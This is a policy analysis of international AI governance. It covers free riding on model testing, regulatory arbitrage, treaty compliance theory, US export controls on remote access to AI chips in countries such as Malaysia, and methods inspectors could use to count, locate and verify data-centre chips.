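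Testing a model for dangerous abilities is closest to a best-shot task. Every customer of a closed model gets much the same product, so one excellent test can serve a hundred governments if they can obtain the result and trust it. Building a hundred testing institutes makes little sense before one or two have reliable access to the models. But Hirshleifer's theory also predicts the most free riding on best-shot tasks. If Britain pays for the testers, other governments can wait for the results, and Britain may then fund fewer tests than the governments would collectively want. Some of the work also has to be local, because a British test may miss failures that appear only in Swahili.

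His more comforting result, that states have little to gain from being the weakest link, may not apply to AI. A country gains nothing by failing to eradicate polio, but it might attract investment, jobs and tax revenue by leaving its data centres unsupervised.

### Do developers move to lax states?

The academic article *AI regulation* treats regulatory arbitrage as a game between governments and companies. A government regulates, and companies may comply, evade the rules or leave. The government can then tolerate some evasion or adopt rules that reach across borders. Companies can also share some of their gains with a lax jurisdiction, which gives its government a reason to keep its rules weak. A single set of rules for all countries would remove this opportunity, but countries' interests differ. *AI regulation* therefore predicts pressure to harmonise rules within groups of countries with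 similar interests, though it expects even this to meet resistance.

Evidence on where developers have located gives this theory little support so far. Frontier developers are nearly all in the United States and China, which have the most capital, engineers and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since California passed Senate Bill 53, but complying with that law costs them little, and a stricter one might have a different effect. A company may also fight a rule instead of moving away from it, as xAI did in Colorado.

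Training runs are easier to move than headquarters. The survey of data-centre projects by Richardson and colleagues shows that American operators already have many sites abroad, but it doesn't record why they chose those places. Cheap electricity, available land, local customers and permission to import chips could explain the choices just as well as lax AI rules could. Companies have also had few rules to avoid, so their choices so far are weak evidence of what they would do if binding duties became common.

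A better test would compare sites with similar electricity prices and access to chips but different rules on training. Until someone makes that comparison, a coalition should treat relocation as a serious possibility for training runs and a less likely one for whole companies.

A developer also gains nothing by moving its chips if the law follows the company. If American law required Larkspur to submit every large training run to an inspector, wherever it took place, leaving Malaysia for a laxer neighbour would not help. Larkspur would have to leave the United States, and leave behind much of its staff and many of its investors. Home-state law is therefore the most effective remedy for arbitrage, and its absence is the most serious gap. Because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, the state with the score of 0.2 could be the richest of the four, and it would need legislation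 rather than training for its regulators.

### Who bears the risk when a model is released

Weak capacity can also expose a state to decisions made elsewhere. People who work on AI governance often argue, sensibly, that some dangerous models will get out whatever regulators do, so societies should become more resilient by securing their power grids, preparing their hospitals and practising their responses to attacks. But a home state's own resilience can mislead it when it is deciding whether a release is safe. If the United States judges a model by how well American hospitals and power companies would cope with its misuse, it ignores countries where the same attack would do more damage.

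The disadvantage comes partly from a lack of skilled people and personal contacts. A power company with three engineers who understand its control software will take longer to recover from an attack than one with three hundred. A government that knows whom to call at OpenAI can ask for a dangerous account to be closed the same day. Even the EU had to wait for access to Mythos 5.

The argument has several weak points. It treats "poorer countries" as one group, although India has a large software industry and the Democratic Republic of Congo does not. A country that runs its water pumps by hand is less exposed to hackers than one that runs them over the internet. Some defences also spread easily. Airports around the world copied new security procedures after the September 2001 attacks, and a software company can send a fix to users in every country, though someone still has to install it. Wealth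 does not guarantee security, as the Medicare breach showed. Delaying a model also delays its benefits, which may be largest where doctors and teachers are scarce.

A state still cannot assume that its own resilience protects people abroad, but these objections show that the gap in protection depends on the threat. A home state could reasonably release a model whose main danger is that it finds flaws in common software, if the repairs reach everyone first. That reasoning would not work for a model that helps people make a biological weapon, because other countries cannot acquire a hospital system as they would a software update.

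### Why states break agreements

A government that signs an agreement to supervise data centres may still fail to do it. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break agreements deliberately. More often, they fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the changes take longer than the treaty allowed.

Some international promises take more government capacity to keep than others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and even the poorest government can refrain from those. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is harder to keep, because power companies and drivers produce the pollution. The state has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them, which takes scientists, officials and money. An agreement on frontier AI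 would mostly resemble the sulphur dioxide promise, because companies train the models.

Ambiguous treaty terms can cause trouble even between capable states. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to be on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviets to build a later radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. An AI agreement that required states to report "serious incidents" without defining them would invite states to test its limits in the same way.

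Chayes and Chayes doubt that sanctions help much, because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and uncertain in their effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this the managerial view. Its remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

Downs and colleagues accept that states usually comply, but think this is because most treaties require little. They compare the treaties to school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in the next district, even though their rehearsals were cut by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose treaties they expect to keep. Judging whether a treaty works without penalties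 therefore requires knowing how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call its depth.

A model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100% shows why the depth of a treaty matters. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the other state will raise its tariffs again. A threat to raise them for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The cheating state has to lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains by cheating, whatever the damage to the other state.

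The two theories imply different policies for AI. Suppose a host state earns an extra $50 million a year by leaving its data centres unsupervised, and its partners have a one-in-four chance of noticing in any year. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than $200 million. Giving the state trained inspectors would not change this calculation, because it could accept them and keep them away from the data centres. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve the penalty needed, so openness is useful under either theory. But if the state has nobody who can inspect a data centre, a $200 million penalty would punish it for failing to do something it cannot do.

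The theories also predict different patterns of failure. If capacity is the main problem, poor states will keep simple promises, such as naming a contact for incident warnings, and break difficult ones, such as inspecting a training run. They will do better once they get help, even if they profit from lax oversight. If incentives are the main problem, failures will cluster in the states that earn the most from developers or data centres, including rich states with plenty of engineers. Those states will accept help but still avoid confronting the companies.

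The existing evidence partly fits both explanations, lack of capacity and lack of incentive. Kenya would still have to find staff to enforce its draft law, whereas the United States has the engineers to enforce binding rules but has chosen a voluntary accord. Incentives would also explain why some states with small AI industries, which have less to lose, have drafted demanding laws, although drafting a law takes little effort.

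Environmental treaties are a little more informative. Barrett credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set limits for only 38 rich countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly replies that the ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so the sanctions may have worked partly because complying was cheap. Oversight of frontier AI could be a small burden for a country that only uses the models but a large one for a country that hopes to win a race to build them.

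An agreement can fail even if every party complies with it. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, every AI developer could publish a safety plan on time without making its models safer.

A coalition should therefore find out why a state is failing before it chooses a remedy. Kenya probably needs people and money first. A host state that profits from laxity may need both help and the threat of a penalty. Chayes and Chayes also point out that penalties work best against countries that are economically and politically weak. The United States could fairly easily cut off a small host state's supply of chips. A group of deployment states that wanted stricter American oversight would have far less leverage, apart from control over access to their own markets.

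## Who controls the AI chips installed in third countries now?

American export law continues to apply to advanced AI chips after they leave the United States. It covers the first sale abroad, resale to another country, and transfers within a country. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need the US government's permission for what it does with chips it already owns. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues these permissions, extended its controls to rented computing power, where customers use the chips over the internet without moving them.

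The main target is China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips there since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries, often legally. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity would make up about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of that capacity, or 18% of China's total, is in Southeast Asia. These figures are hard to confirm because Malaysia hosts many of the data centres and its government has no records of their customers.

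### What the rule requires

The new rule is an end-use control, so it depends on who will use the chips and for what. According to National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other listed states access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule treats a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba like Alibaba itself.

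Data centres that share computing work over a network count as one, so dividing servers between buildings does not by itself keep a company under the threshold. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the control can apply when the direct customer is from an unlisted country but is training a model for a Chinese company. The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence then.

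Exporters have to obtain evidence that the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The American agency gets customers checked at foreign data centres by putting the duty on exporters it can punish. The exporters then pass the questions on to the data centres.

Computing used only to recommend products or content, such as suggestions in an online shop, is exempt if the parties file a report with BIS.

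Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to companies from the listed states have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can carry out this threat without help from the host state by stopping the next shipment of chips.

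Lawyers may still dispute the extent of BIS's authority. BIS claims that its older rules already required a licence when a company from a listed state had remote use of more than half of the chips' computing power. Holland & Knight writes that BIS advises companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable. Many people in Washington thought that BIS lacked clear authority over cloud computing, which helped a bill to extend that authority pass the House of Representatives, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

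### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The White House used nearly the same conversion in January 2025, when it equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip. TechCrunch put the new threshold at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 380 chips, each twice as powerful as an H100, would reach that threshold.

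This is a small amount of compute by the standards of frontier AI, about an eighth of that in Japan's ABCI 3.0 machine. A customer that rented exactly 12 million TPP and got 40% of the chips' top speed in practice could run about 3 × 10^17 calculations a second. At that rate, it would take almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

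BIS therefore requires licences for projects much smaller than those the main safety laws cover. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny computing power to a rival. It would be a strange choice for a safety regulator, although 758 chips are enough for some post-training and for running a finished model.

### Licences by country

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. The United States thinks chips sent to these five countries are more likely to be diverted to users whom the controls are meant to exclude. BIS will decide case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. BIS can add more countries to the list, and The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department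 may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

For companies with American headquarters or an American parent, the exporter can file monthly reports instead of applying for a licence. The reports name the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes under a separate provision. National Law Review and Morrison Foerster list only the five countries, while Holland & Knight also describes a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception when everyone involved has prior approval. This requirement probably continues an earlier arrangement. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries but kept the licence requirement for AI chips (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS exempted the UAE government, certain American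 companies and two AI companies based in the UAE. If those two have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval.

Larkspur can help to show how the two kinds of control fit together.

| Invented case | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| Larkspur installs 20,000 chips in its own data centre in Malaysia | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A Malaysian cloud company buys 2,000 chips to serve Malaysian banks | A licence, because of the country |
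| A Norwegian data centre buys 800 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | A licence, because of the customer |
| A Norwegian data centre buys 800 H100s to rent to Larkspur | No licence under this rule |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences worldwide and capped how many chips most countries could buy, with an exception for a group of allies. Data-centre operators could have applied for approval to import more. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could have obtained a "universal" approval, which covered sites in many countries but limited where they put their computing power, and companies from most other countries could have obtained a "national" one (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips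 and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models.

Chip companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. By July, officials had drafted narrower restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power a country like Malaysia could accumulate, regardless of who used it. The draft sets no national quota and relies on checking customers and approving shipments. It also drops the control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule that applied to AI models directly.

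### Malaysia

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). Data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment the country approved between January and September 2026. The government therefore has strong reasons both to keep American chips coming and to avoid frightening customers away.

Malaysia's government doesn't know who many of the data centres' customers are. In late November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose the information, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with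 their clients.

The problem is worst in colocation, where the operator provides a building, electricity, cooling and a network connection, and the tenant brings its own servers. If the tenant rents those servers to someone else, the building's owner may not know who is using them, so a ministry that questions only the owner may not find out either. YTL Power, a Malaysian company with data centres in the southern state of Johor, says that the American rule does not affect its colocation services. If it is right, its tenants will have to do most of the checking.

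The New York Times reported in November that one of those tenants, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in a YTL data centre on behalf of Alibaba, which may have given Alibaba remote access to them. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials have been investigating since 2024 over whether it diverted chips to China. These are allegations, and YTL called reports that its data centres had helped to transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Megaspeed says that it takes its duties under US export law seriously, and it has hired an American law firm to review its chips (*Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*).

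The reports raise the questions of whether anyone sent the chips out of Malaysia and whether a Chinese company used them from abroad. Johari said on 12 November that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. Malaysia had the power to ask whether chips had left the country, but it apparently had no law against renting out chips installed there.

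Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from anyone who exports, tranships or moves high-performance American AI chips through the country. The Straits Times dates the requirement to July 2026, but that is probably a mistake, unless the ministry also added something in 2026. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* described the requirement a year earlier, and Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) dates it to 14 July 2025, under a catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Reuters also said in November 2026 that the controls dated from the previous year.

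On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export law, and BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not name the products or the intended recipients (The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing (Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*).

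Within a day, Malaysia's investment authority prepared a notice advising every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. This went further than the American listing, which controls the supply of certain goods and technology but does not forbid all business with the companies. The ministry also corrected BIS, which had listed three of the companies under Malaysia. Tan reports that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian and, according to Malaysian records, neither runs nor rents a data centre in Malaysia. Even a supplier state with a large enforcement agency needs the host country's records to get such details right.

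The government now wants data centres to disclose their operators and locations, the number of AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, which offers a rough check on the chip count. Johari has said the law will require this disclosure. The digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The American deadline for existing rentals is in February, so operators may have to give their suppliers information about their customers before any Malaysian law requires them to give it to the government.

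### What the rule does for oversight

The November rule gives data centres a reason to collect information that a host state with few powers would struggle to get. An operator can cite a confidentiality agreement to refuse a ministry's request, but it will find it harder to refuse a supplier that cannot ship its next order of chips without the information.

But this information goes to exporters and BIS. Malaysia would need an agreement with Washington to see the monthly reports, or a law of its own to get the customer records. Such a law would create fairly little extra work for operators, since they could give the ministry a copy of the records they already prepare for their suppliers. The MBSB analyst suggests a secure and confidential reporting system, so that the authorities can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Under the government's current plan, however,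 data centres will have to declare only chips under US export controls. A data centre filled with other chips would have none to declare, even if its customers were training equally powerful models on them.

Customer records also contain very little information about safety. Larkspur could use its 20,000 chips in Malaysia to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the November rule would require only reports about the chips. If a Chinese company wanted to rent 800 H100s in the same building to train a model that reads X-rays, the data centre would have to get a licence. BIS does not ask either company for test results, a description of the model or a plan for dealing with accidents. The rule was not designed to assess safety, so a coalition should not mistake the controls for supervision of frontier developers.

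The rule shows how a supplier state can stop companies from moving to laxer hosts. A Chinese company that left Malaysia for a neighbour with weaker rules would face the same American control there. No host state could have achieved this alone, and a coalition of hosts would have found it difficult. The rule works because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so it would work less well if suppliers outside American control sold comparable chips.

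Host states have little say in how Washington uses this power. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. They wrote it for American security, and other American interests affect the terms each host gets. When BIS relaxed its controls on the UAE, it cited military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, as well as the country's own export controls. Malaysia can improve its enforcement, but it cannot easily offer similar military cooperation or investment.

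Enforcement also depends on relations between the United States and China. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. China has called the November rule economic coercion and promised to protect its interests. Malaysia, which has six Alibaba Cloud data centres, could be hurt by measures from either side.

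In principle, BIS could use the same licences to promote safety by approving shipments only to data centres whose customers let outsiders test their largest models. That would give a host like Malaysia a safety check it could not impose itself. But American companies need no licence for Malaysia as long as their suppliers file the monthly reports, and nearly all the frontier developers outside China are American. A safety condition would therefore miss most of these developers unless the US government first removed the exemption for American companies.

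## What could joint inspectors measure at a data centre, and what would they miss?

Inspectors at a data centre can try to find out how many chips it holds, who is using them, and what they are computing. Each question needs different evidence. A customs officer can help count chips without knowing anything about AI. To identify the users, inspectors need the operator's customer records. To learn what the chips are computing, they need access to software that usually belongs to a company in another country.

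*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Its effectiveness ratings are judgements, not experimental results. The paper covers American export controls, so a coalition of host states would have to reassign many of the jobs it gives to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

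### Registers of chips

A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. The host state can build half of it from customs declarations, and the state that supplies the chips can build the other half from exporters' sales records. If exporters sold 30,000 chips for one site and customs recorded only 24,000, somebody has to explain the difference. A small regulator would need little more than a database, a few clerks and a supplier state willing to share its records.

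Chips are hard to trace because they pass through many hands. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server makers such as Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to trace every sale. They rate document checks low for effectiveness, partly because people can forge documents. They suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) create a central register, which would also need help from resellers and foreign governments. BIS's existing records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many are on site today.

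*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the data centres for just 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

A register also has to be updated as chips are replaced. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 30,000 chips would replace about 135 a year, and each chip removed would appear to be missing unless the operator reported the change.

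### Location checks built into chips

An advanced AI chip holds a secret key that can prove its identity. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take five milliseconds there and back, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A quick reply to a server in Johor could therefore easily rule out Shanghai, but it would not easily show whether the chip was in Johor or in Singapore, just across the strait.

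Avellar and Grunewald rate this method high for effectiveness and low for intrusion. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Chipmakers would do most of the work, so a host state could pay very little. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect a theft from a warehouse. A capable adversary could also distort the timing or compromise the servers.

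Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool, which is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates location from reply times and other data from the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It runs on the customer's servers, reports to an Nvidia cloud service, and has no satellite positioning or remote off switch (World Journal, *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*).

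Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's world total. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia designed the requirement around BIS inspections, so a host state that wanted the results would have to require operators to hand them over.

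The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such checks more common. It would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing.

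In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but it had not yet become law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose on-site audits instead of timed messages, so the law may not put location checks in every chip.

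### What a 50 MW electricity reading shows

Electricity is easy for a host to measure, because the power company already has a meter at the site. Malaysia plans to collect figures on both chip imports and electricity use, but a reading is a poor way to count chips. Suppose a data centre draws 50 MW. To turn this into a number of chips, an inspector needs three more figures:

- Overhead is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, so it accounts for cooling and other losses. The assumption here is 1.2 to 1.4.
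- Power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the server, network and storage. The assumption is 1.4 to 2.0 kW.
- Load is the share of this full power that the equipment is using. The assumption is 70% to 100%.

The number of chips is the site's power divided by the product of these three figures:

- Lowest count: 50,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 2.0 × 1.00) ≈ 18,000 chips
- Highest count: 50,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.4 × 0.70) ≈ 43,000 chips

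A data centre falls under the new American rule on remote access once it has 758 H100s. The gap of 25,000 chips is about 33 times that number.

The assumptions about power are plausible, but the true range may be wider. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 W and its newer B200 at 1,000 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies a chip's power by 2.03 to allow for other hardware, which gives 1.4 kW and 2.0 kW. It applies that multiplier to every type of chip, a limitation it acknowledges. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a server with four H100s and a total rating of 3.52 kW, or 0.88 kW per chip. Using that figure would raise the highest estimate to about 68,000 chips, though it counts only the processors.

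The load could also be below 70%, because a large AI computer's average draw is usually well below its peak. Idle chips barely affect the reading, since the four-chip server draws only 420 W when idle. Ten thousand idle H100s would therefore add about 1.4 MW to the site's 50 MW, after multiplying by 1.3 for overhead. That overhead figure is also uncertain and may be too low for a hot country, where cooling takes more power.

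Other records narrow the range. Suppose an import register shows that all the chips are B200s, so the inspector can use 2.0 kW per chip. On a visit, the inspector compares the meter for the whole site with the one for the computers and finds that the site uses 1.3 times as much power as the computers alone. The operator's logs show an average load of 85%.

| What the inspector knows | Chips consistent with 50 MW |
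|---|---|
| Meter reading only | 18,000 to 43,000 |
| Type of chip as well | 18,000 to 30,000 |
| Type and overhead | 19,000 to 27,000 |
| Type, overhead and load | About 23,000 |

If the register lists 30,000 chips, the meter reading alone gives no cause for suspicion, but all the figures together leave about 7,000 chips unaccounted for. These may still be in boxes, since operators sometimes install chips long after importing them, or they may have left the country, and someone would have to inspect the site to find out.

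Inspectors need to know the type of chip to do the calculation. Tom's Hardware notes that Malaysia's trade minister did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that estimates based on power use are difficult where operators mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

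Electricity records can also help inspectors find undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data centre's cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. They caution that their 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A site with just enough H100s to reach the American threshold would draw only about 1 MW, so it could easily escape notice.

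### Counting chips on site

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective. Inspectors get the inventory and a map of the racks, then check serial numbers, photograph the equipment and report any differences. The operator has to let them in, and the host country's law has to give them the right to enter.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. They should pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, because a sample taken from the racks would leave out any that are missing. If a quarter of the registered chips were missing, a random sample of ten would include at least one missing chip 94% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

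Inspectors also have to check that the equipment works. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working copies of servers, staged for inspectors after the real ones had been shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs and check the identity of the staff who show them round.

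Whether inspections are a surprise also matters. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

Visits take skilled people, but perhaps not many. If each visit took a team of three a week, including paperwork, visiting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres twice a year would require about eight full-time inspectors. Many of those sites may have few AI chips and need less attention.

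Video is a cheaper option. An inspector in another country can ask staff to carry a camera to a particular rack, open a server and hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this method as medium, because a company might stage the scene or fake the video with AI. Inspectors could also ask an operator to send a particular chip to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. This would be hard to evade, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, and the office would need secure storage and trained staff.

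An inspection shows only what is in the data centre that day, so a coalition could watch the entrances and install cameras to detect changes between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras are probably good enough. But even a perfect count of the chips would not identify someone using them remotely from another country.

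### Who is using the chips

To identify the users, inspectors need the records of the company that rents out the computing power, usually the tenant in a colocation site. That company checks new customers much as a bank does. It collects their names, addresses and owners, compares these with sanctions lists, and asks what the customers will do with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of thorough checks as medium, because complex ownership can still hide the real customer.

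Billing records also show how much computing each customer bought. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed achieved and the time in seconds gives the total number of calculations. If a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days and the chips achieve 40% of their top speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At 30%, the total is about 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Inspectors therefore can't always tell from the bill whether a customer has crossed the threshold, because only the customer may know accurately what share of the top speed the chips achieved.

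Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report these totals twice a year. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and describe it as new to export control. A small regulator could do much of the checking from an office, but it would need auditors who understand the logs. Customers could split their work between providers, so regulators would also have to compare reports from several companies and countries. The totals also don't show whether a customer was training a new model or running an old one.

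A warning before training begins would be more useful. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a system in which developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud company would confirm that they had done so before providing large amounts of compute. The brief, written by independent scientists, calls this technically feasible but does not assess the politics.

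### What the chips are computing

Inspectors would find it hardest to determine what a model is being trained to do, because chips perform much the same arithmetic whether it is learning to read X-rays or to design a virus. A power meter can show how heavily the chips are being used, but not what data they are processing or for what purpose. Inspectors could find out by examining the code, data and weights, but these are also what the developer most wants to protect.

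*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines possible ways to check the work without exposing these secrets. One is attestation, in which a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement about itself. Chips can already prove their identity this way. In future they might also sign a record of the programs they ran, which an inspector could compare with the developer's declaration. Another method would use devices between the chips to record the data they exchange. A third would rerun part of a declared job on a secure machine to see whether the results match. It would also use power sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing done.

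None of these is ready for a regulator to rely on. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A host would also have to trust a chip that a foreign company designed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says experts disagree widely about hardware that rival states could trust. Optimists expect that reaching large-scale production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Few small regulators could develop such hardware themselves, but they could let researchers try it at a local data centre.

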